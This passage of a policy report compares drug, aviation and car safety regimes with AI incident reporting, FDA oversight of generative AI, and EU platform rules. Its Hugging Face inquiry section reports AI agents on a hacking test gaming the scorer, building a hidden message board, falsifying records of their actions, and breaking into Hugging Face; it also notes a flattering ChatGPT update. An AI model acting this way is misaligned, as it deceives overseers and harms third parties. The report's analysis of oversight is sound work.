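The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans took it. In 2000 a trial found more heart attacks among patients on Vioxx than among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The maker, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on new wording for the label. In September 2004 another trial, testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients on Vioxx as among those on a placebo. The difference became clear only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug within days of the result.

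The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Reports from individual doctors did little to reveal this, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor who saw one had no particular reason to suspect the painkiller. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require new safety studies and label changes after approval. It also told the agency to build a system for searching insurance claims and medical records, where researchers can compare people who take a drug with people who don't.

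### Finding a signal in the reports

An American drug company must tell the FDA about any serious and unexpected side effect within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients can also choose to report problems. FDA reviewers search these reports for signals, which are patterns suggesting that a product may be causing harm.

One of their tools is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about one product, and 30 of them mention liver damage. It also holds 20,000 reports about all other products, and 100 of those mention liver damage. The ratio is:

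(30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 20,000) = 3% ÷ 0.5% = 6

The share of reports that mention liver damage is six times as large for this product as for the others. At the others' rate, about 5 of this product's 1,000 reports would mention it.

Reviewers commonly look further when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests chance is an unlikely explanation. In 2001 Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Susan Davis tried this rule on 15 drugs that were new to the British market. It produced 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. The rule can find real side effects, but the exercise couldn't show how many it missed.

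A ratio of 6 doesn't mean that users of the product face six times the risk, because the database doesn't record how many people used each product. If 30 million people took this one and 50 million took the others, there would be one report of liver damage per million users of this product and two per million users of the others. The product would look safer than average, and its ratio would be high only because there were few reports of other problems with it.

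Uneven reporting also distorts the ratio. If 10 of the first 980 reports had mentioned liver damage, the ratio would have been about 2. A news story that prompted 20 more people to report it would have raised the ratio to 6 without any change in the drug. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that the typical reporting system also missed 94% of side effects.

A signal is therefore a reason to investigate. Reviewers read the individual cases, search medical records and sometimes require a new trial. They can then change the label, write to doctors or restrict who may prescribe the drug. The FDA generally can't order a drug recall, but companies nearly always agree to one because the agency can withdraw the drug's approval. Regulators tend to escalate slowly. Among monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs, most new boxed warnings followed a milder warning about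 the same danger, typically 3.6 years earlier, according to *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*.

### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner on its way to Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

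The FAA began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the work. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now send NASA about 100,000 reports a year. Its staff remove the names, warn the FAA and manufacturers about urgent hazards, and publish a searchable database.

People who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA later learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as long as the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, or anyone with another violation in the previous five years.

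The main evidence that the system works is the number of people who use it and the hazards they have revealed. Nobody has measured how many crashes it has prevented. NASA warns that the reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them.

The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* proposed a similar confidential database for people who work on AI. Judging by the FAA's failed first attempt in aviation, engineers will probably be more candid with a body that has no power to punish them or their employer.

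### Investigators who do not assign blame

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department in 1975, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. It can take custody of wreckage and demand documents and testimony. It determines the probable cause of an accident but not who is legally liable, and the law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages.

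The National Transportation Safety Board can recommend changes but can't order them. The FAA must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them. By the board's count, regulators and companies have adopted about 80% of its recommendations.

The case of the Boeing 737's rudder is good evidence that persistent investigators can find a hidden fault, and that a near miss can be as informative as a crash. In 1991 a 737 rolled over and crashed in Colorado, killing 25 people, and the board couldn't determine why. In 1994 another crashed near Pittsburgh, killing 132. A third rolled unexpectedly in 1996 but landed safely, so its crew could tell investigators what had happened. In 1999 the board concluded that a jammed valve could make the rudder move the opposite way from the pilots' command. The FAA then ordered a redesign of the rudder controls throughout the fleet.

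The US National Transportation Safety Board depends on companies for expertise when it investigates a plane crash. It invites the manufacturer and the airline to help gather facts, though it writes the analysis itself. Researchers at RAND warned in 1999 that this could create conflicts of interest, since the companies expect lawsuits over the same accident.

### Recalling cars and their software

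American car makers can sell a new model without prior approval if they certify that it meets federal standards. Regulators therefore rely on recalls to address many of the safety problems that approval is meant to catch in aircraft. A company that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days, notify owners and repair the cars free of charge. The agency can also investigate complaints and order a recall.

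The economists Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benítez-Silva estimated in 2011 that a 10% rise in a car model's recall rate reduced its accidents by 0.8% to 1.6%. Their study was observational, but it is some of the better evidence that recalls save lives. The effect would probably be larger if more owners responded, because roughly a third of cars in a typical recall never get the repair.

Regulators can also have the data and fail to act on it. General Motors knew for years that some of its ignition switches could slip while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. NHTSA officials considered an investigation in 2007 and 2010, but decided against it both times. GM recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund linked 124 deaths to the fault.

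Software has made recalls easier to carry out, but delivering an update doesn't prove that the fault is gone. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and sent the fix over the internet. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix worked, after 20 crashes involving cars that had received it.

Self-driving cars are an early test of reporting rules for AI. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. The company later recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, paid the agency $1.5 million and admitted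 to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Officials learned about the dragging because there was a video, but few people outside an AI developer could find a comparable record of what a model did.

### Duties to report AI incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to require reports of serious incidents from frontier developers. It covers four kinds of incident:

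- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

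New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, created an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two laws).

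The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its voluntary code of practice sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
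| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | Also the chain of events, the response and, as they become known, the causes |

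The California deadline comes from the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack. California also requires the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* gives the New York deadline, based on the version Hochul signed in December 2025. Under the European code, a developer also updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

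The American thresholds for reporting AI incidents are far higher than those for drugs. A drug company must report a serious, unexpected side effect in a single patient. If one user died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged it, California's law probably wouldn't require a report, because the death would involve neither a catastrophe nor, on most readings, a loss of control. The law also doesn't cover most near misses, although people in aviation have learned a great deal from theirs.

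The public will learn little from the California reports. They are exempt from public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Secrecy may encourage candour, as it does at NASA. But NASA publishes its reports with the names removed, and can protect a pilot's identity because there are hundreds of thousands of others. There are only about five frontier developers, so a summary detailed enough to be useful might reveal which company it described.

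Both states let members of the public report incidents, and each can accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own. Neither state gives developers the immunity that pilots receive or has an equivalent of the NTSB to find out why an incident happened.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI arranged something closer to an outside investigation after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It invited two employees of the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

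The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from a shared store, and one agent found that it could leave messages there by creating folders. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board.

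Within hours they had worked out how to generate a valid flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI's version didn't check this. Some built easier versions of the target programs and tried to have them loaded in place of the originals, though the investigators never saw this succeed. Others tried to alter the records of their own actions, and some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest.

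About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were looking for records of earlier tests that would show how the scorer worked, and seem to have cared less about stealing answers. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. The investigators found that about 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their own records, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The falsifications the investigators found were small experiments.

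These findings are valuable, and OpenAI might not have published them on its own. Its staff answered the investigators' questions and supplied more data when asked. The first set of records covered only about 285 agents, and the investigators revised their account substantially after OpenAI provided the rest. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

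The terms were still much weaker than those of a crash investigation:

| | NTSB | METR inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The law requires it | OpenAI's invitation |
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| Evidence | Can compel documents and testimony and hold wreckage | Could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems |
| Tests | Can examine and test the parts involved | Could not run the main model |
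| Publication | The board decides | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The agreed dates excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. An NTSB report would normally cover all of these. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the report could quote.

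The investigators took no payment, apart from about $400,000 worth of free computing for their analysis. Wijk and colleagues disclose that, while drafting the report, they were aware that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't face this problem, because airlines can't refuse its investigations.

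There were more than a thousand very long records, too many for people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

Investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the attack. They therefore lost one of the few advantages that AI investigators have over crash investigators, the ability to put a preserved model back in the same situation hundreds of times and change one detail at a time, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. A reporting law could require developers to preserve the model and its records after a serious incident and give investigators supervised access to both.

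The break-in might not trigger a report in California. Nobody died or was injured, so it would have to qualify as deception that materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in better. But the AI Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking.

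METR wants companies to log all such incidents and open the most serious ones to independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for "NTSB-level access", required by law if companies don't offer it. A legal requirement makes most sense when an incident harms another company, as this one did, because the victim had no say in the terms of the inquiry.

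### How the FDA treats generative AI

The FDA regulates AI when it is part of a medical device. It has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, but MedTech Dive reports that most do not use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments by 19 October.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates a device on how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Software that estimates a patient's risk of heart disease would rank low on independence, while software that starts a treatment on its own would rank high. The FDA would then assess the device somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with a broad set of standard tests followed by trials in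 more realistic settings. One option is a "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a working clinic but staff don't see or use its answers.

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) welcomes the idea because a trial tests one version of a product before launch, while monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies through FDA review, so its clients would benefit from lighter requirements before sale.

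The exchange is fair only if the monitoring happens, and Carpenter and Ezell noted that drug companies have often left promised follow-up studies unfinished. A company has a strong incentive to finish a study it needs to enter the market, but much less once the drug is earning money. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted in MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to provide updates themselves.

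Many of these medical devices will run on models from other companies, which can change them without asking the device maker. The paper asks how device makers should detect such changes. It also suggests that model developers could file confidential information with the FDA for device makers to cite in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, so a developer with little revenue from medicine might not do it.

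None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not draft guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legislation.

The agency is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, selected companies may supply certain devices, before they are authorised, to patients in a related Medicare programme for chronic conditions such as diabetes, back pain and depression. The FDA agrees not to enforce some of its usual requirements. In return, it expects companies to collect data on how patients fare, report harmful events and new risks (perhaps every six months), and eventually apply for authorisation. The pilot excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to patients, and the FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers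 for each of four groups of conditions.

The FDA (2026) announced the pilot's first participant, the glucose monitor company Dexcom, in July. Another is Limbic, whose product Unpacked may be the first generative AI device to do substantial clinical work in the United States under such an arrangement, according to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*. It isn't clear that the FDA may legally let some devices on to the market without authorisation while requiring it of similar ones outside the pilot, as FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) points out.

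TEMPO limits early access by number, setting and severity of risk, which makes it a useful precedent for AI products with a narrow purpose. It would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, whose users may ask it for anything. Many patients with chronic conditions improve or decline for reasons unrelated to the product they are using, so the pilot will provide weaker evidence than a randomised trial unless participants arrange a comparison group.

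### Watching and withdrawing a hosted model

In some ways a hosted model is easier to monitor than a drug. The developer can count every conversation, so it can calculate how often a problem occurs instead of relying on a ratio between reports. It can compare two versions by assigning users to them at random. It can also withdraw a bad version from everyone at once, without waiting for owners to return it.

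OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it made the chatbot excessively flattering, to the point of praising bad ideas and encouraging harmful impulses. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Users complained almost immediately, and OpenAI began restoring the old version within days, whereas the painkiller Vioxx stayed on the market for more than five years.

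But that fault was visible to anyone who used the product. To find rarer and more serious misuse, a developer has to search private conversations, and even a small error rate can flag many harmless ones. Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day and one in a million is dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would find 90 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Staff would have to read more than 1,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, unless another automated check narrowed them down. People discuss their health, work and marriages with chatbots, and many businesses pay for terms under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. Developers can reduce the intrusion by having software summarise patterns across many users, but this is better at finding common problems than a single attacker.

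Even a complete record of conversations may not reveal whether a model caused harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would be expected to die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect. Reports of such deaths therefore can't show by themselves whether the chatbot raised the risk of suicide, lowered it or had no effect. Reports of heart attacks among people taking Vioxx had the same weakness.

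Randomly assigning users to one of two versions could give a better answer, and developers already run such comparisons for commercial reasons. It would be wrong to give people a version the developer suspects is dangerous, but a developer could test whether a new safeguard helps before giving it to everyone. The developer would still need to learn what happened to people after their conversations, which is usually recorded in medical or police files that it has no right to see. Drug regulators solved part of this problem by arranging access to insurance data, but no regulator has done the same for chatbots.

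A model is hard to withdraw once customers depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Businesses have more at stake, since a change of model can break software built around the old one. The June shutdown of Mythos 5 cut off security teams in the middle of their work. A sudden withdrawal could one day disable a medical device whose maker had done nothing wrong.

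Developers could prepare for a model's withdrawal by keeping an earlier, tested version running for customers to fall back on, much as airlines keep spare aircraft. They could also tell hospitals and other critical users in advance how a withdrawal would work. A regulator could often restrict only the dangerous function, as an airworthiness directive can forbid one manoeuvre while the aircraft keeps flying. The regulator could then reserve full suspension for faults that a narrower restriction can't contain. The FRONTIER Act would allow full suspension for imminent catastrophic risks.

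## Social media rules and content moderation

Social media companies have spent two decades monitoring what appears on their services and removing some of it. At first, governments protected them from most lawsuits over users' posts. More recently, Britain and the European Union have required platforms to study and reduce the harm their services may cause. AI developers face similar decisions about what their models write and draw, and the EU now applies similar duties to them.

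### How platforms moderate

A platform starts with a written policy. If the policy bans threats, for example, it has to specify whether a joke between friends counts. Software then checks posts against the policy. To find known images of child abuse, it compares uploads with a database of digital fingerprints. For most other material, it uses a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform might automatically remove posts with very high scores and send less certain cases to human reviewers, along with posts that users have reported.

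Users can usually appeal when a platform removes their post. A few Facebook and Instagram cases reach the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up and funds. Platforms also act against accounts, often with a warning for a first offence and a suspension or ban for repeated ones.

AI companies moderate content much as social media platforms do. They publish usage policies, run classifiers on requests and answers, and close accounts. They also train their models to refuse some requests. Fingerprint databases are much less useful to them, because a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match.

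### Rare harms and false alarms

When harmful content is rare, most of a moderation filter's alarms are false, as in a developer's search for dangerous conversations. Suppose that 100 of a model's 1,000,000 outputs are harmful. A filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

100 × 0.95 = 95 correct flags

999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false flags

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged outputs would be harmful. Human review would not fully solve the problem. If reviewers correctly judged 90% of the harmful flagged outputs and 90% of the harmless ones, they would block about 86 harmful outputs and 1,000 harmless ones. The filter's false-alarm rate would have to be about 100 times lower for half of its flags to be correct.

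The same filter works well on a common problem. If a tenth of all outputs were spam, the filter would make 95,000 correct flags and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its flags would be right. A platform can therefore delete spam automatically but needs to be more careful with rare offences. A company can also choose a milder response when it is unsure. When Fable 5's filters flag a request, the user gets an answer from an older model, which harms an innocent user much less than losing an account would.

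### Immunity for other people's words

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it screened messages for offensive content. Another court had earlier cleared CompuServe, which did no screening. Companies therefore had a legal reason not to moderate, which Congress removed in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under the law, courts can't treat a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and the site can remove objectionable material in good faith. The immunity has exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright.

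Section 230 probably does not cover what a model writes. The immunity applies only to information provided by someone else, and anyone even partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider. The law's sponsors, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, have said that it does not protect AI output, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Defenders of immunity reply that a model responds to a user's request and draws on text that other people wrote. Their argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page than when it invents a criminal accusation against a real person.

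In a prominent 2024 lawsuit, a mother sued Character.AI, whose chatbot had held long conversations with her 14-year-old son before he died by suicide. The company relied on the First Amendment instead of Section 230, so the case did not resolve whether Section 230 protects chatbot companies. A judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

The case for immunity is also weaker for AI. Section 230 spares a platform from having to check billions of posts written by other people. An AI developer may have just as much material to check, but it has more ways to prevent bad answers because it trains the system that produces them.

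### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 also protects websites that host other people's content, but they lose the protection if they know about illegal material and fail to act quickly. They must give users reasons for removing a post, and all but the smallest platforms must offer an appeal.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, have further duties. At least once a year, each must assess the systemic risks its service creates. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the law does not define this term but lists four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public security, and harm to health, children or victims of gender-based violence.

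The company then has to reduce the risks it finds, for example by changing its recommendation system. An outside auditor checks its compliance every year. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), the company must correct any fault the auditor finds, document the correction and undergo another evaluation. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

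The DSA also has a rule that resembles a pre-release check on an AI model. A platform must assess a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. The platform does not need the Commission's permission to launch.

### What the assessments, audits and fines showed

Three large accounting firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA Observatory, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). One of them, EY, audited five of the eight social media platforms in that round (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). The platforms choose and pay these firms, and many already had business relationships with them (Tech Policy Press, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*).

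The auditors were still critical. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every service except Wikipedia received a negative overall opinion in 2024. In the 2025 round, 19 services did, while the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments. Results for individual duties look much better, because failing a few duties can make the overall opinion negative. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, found that negative opinions on individual duties fell from 11% to 6% between the two rounds and positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

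A good audit did not protect a company from enforcement. In the first half of 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Stripchat and three other pornography sites, criticising their risk assessments and their reliance on visitors to declare their own age. It also opened proceedings against Snapchat over child safety. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes these cases as part of closer official scrutiny of companies' own assessments. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". A Commission official had earlier told MLex that the first audits were diligent and "by and large a success".

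By July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines:

| Company | Date | Fine | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading verification badges, poor advertising records, and barriers to researchers |
| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the same risk |

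Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping. The European Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, according to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Officials could then compare Temu's assessment with evidence the company did not control. An AI regulator could gather similar evidence by testing a model through ordinary customer accounts.

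The process was slow. The Commission opened the Temu case in October 2024 and imposed the fine 19 months later. It did not accept the company's plan to correct the faults until October 2026, and Temu then had four months to produce an interim assessment (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

Annual reports can also record a problem without leading to a solution. On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that the risk from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four assessments. It also faulted Meta's tools for reporting such advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

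Companies dispute many of the findings. AliExpress called its fine disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). In February the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling and other features were addictive, which TikTok called "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and limit the risk of its feed showing people one distressing video after another. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, expects this finding to affect other platforms with similar feeds. The American government has joined X's attempt to overturn its fine, according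 to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

These figures count opinions and penalties rather than harm, so they don't show whether the DSA has made people safer. They do show that companies' own assessments miss a lot. Jahangir reports that the board of national regulators also found in July that outsiders consistently identified risks the platforms had missed.

### What chatbots and platforms have in common

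Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, a position paper that a leading machine-learning conference published in 2025, compares the two technologies on 21 features. They match on 12. These are some of the most relevant to regulation:

| Feature | Generative AI | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| The company moderates content | Yes | Yes |
| Users can't see how the system makes decisions | Yes | Yes |
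| The system adapts to each user | Yes | Yes |
| The system connects users to one another | No | Yes |
| Content keeps arriving without a request | No | Yes |
| Moderation usually happens before the user sees the content | Yes | No |
| The system serves many purposes | Yes | No |

Appel considers most of the differences a matter of degree. She makes four recommendations:

1. Counter bias and the suspicion of it. In 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis, which led to accusations of anti-conservative bias like those Facebook had faced for years. Appel cites a review that found no evidence of such bias on social media, but several studies have found that chatbots lean left. She suggests explaining decisions, opening systems to researchers, setting up oversight boards, consulting the public and giving users more choice.
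2. Address specific concerns, such as elections and young people's wellbeing, and hire enough staff to deal with abuse.
3. Pay for research that combines computing with social science, to find out whether safeguards work.
4. Employ people with local knowledge around the world, because a company that understands only American users may serve others badly or miss signs of violence.

Some scholars struggled to get data from social media companies or lost access to it. She therefore wants AI companies to give researchers lasting access and freedom to publish, and she supports legal protection for people who test systems in good faith.

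Appel has worked on two research projects with Meta, which she discloses. Her recommendations mostly describe measures platforms have tried, and there is little evidence on how well many of them worked. She covers only content moderation, so she doesn't address whether a developer should release a dangerous model.

Some evidence supports the accusations of hidden decisions. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the moderation policies of 14 American generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. The policies generally covered what users may not create, how the company detects it and what happens to offenders. But they were scattered over many web pages and gave little detail on how to report a harmful output or appeal a decision.

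Gao and colleagues also studied Reddit discussions of six of the tools. Users' examples showed that the filters often blocked malicious requests, but many people complained of unjustified refusals and got little help in challenging them. People with complaints are more likely to post, so the study can't show how common such mistakes are. A filter that wrongly flagged 10,000 of every million outputs, as in the example above, would give users many reasons to complain. AI companies could adopt the DSA's requirement to give reasons and hear appeals, at least when they suspend an account.

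### Sites that host models

Some websites have to moderate AI models. Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face or Civitai, a site for image generators, and the company decides whether others may download it. It can remove the model, require users to ask for access, or attach conditions to its use. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale, 2024) examines this kind of moderation.

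A reviewer can read a post in seconds but can learn little from a model's weights without running the model. A model may also have both good and bad uses. In 2022 a YouTuber trained a model on posts from a notoriously offensive section of the forum 4chan and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Some researchers thought it could help them study hateful language, but Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads.

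Other models have a clearer purpose. In 2025, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to make images of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models targeted women. Making one can take as few as 20 photographs of the victim.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models that depict real people, under pressure from its payment processors. Users then copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, the news site 404 Media reported in July. A host's ban can make a model harder to find, but it works much better if other hosts have the same rule.

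### European duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act borrows the phrase "systemic risk" from the Digital Services Act (DSA) and applies it to the most capable general-purpose models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* explains that the DSA selects platforms by their reach, while the AI Act defines the risk itself. Under the AI Act, the risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant effect on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through products that use the model.

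The EU AI Act states its general duties briefly, and its code of practice fills in the details. The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Services with 45 million monthly EU users | Models presumed risky if training used more than 10²⁵ operations |
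| When they assess risk | Every year, and before launching critical features | Before release, and again as the model or its risks change |
| Who checks | A paid auditor, then the Commission | Independent evaluators in many cases, then the Commission's AI Office |
| Researchers' right to data | Yes, for vetted researchers | No general right |
| Largest fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

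A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a report on a model by the time it releases the model, but does not have to wait for approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The AI Act's threshold, which is based on training compute, suits dangerous capabilities better than a copy of the DSA's user threshold would, because a model can help someone attack a power grid long before it has 45 million users. But a compute threshold misses smaller models that are good at one harmful task, such as the image generators on Civitai.

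The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a platform builds a model into its service. The AI Act's preamble suggests that a provider that manages the model's risks under the DSA should normally be presumed to meet the AI Act's duties, unless the model poses significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. That presumption makes sense only if the platform includes the model in its DSA risk assessment.

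### Sexualised images made with Grok

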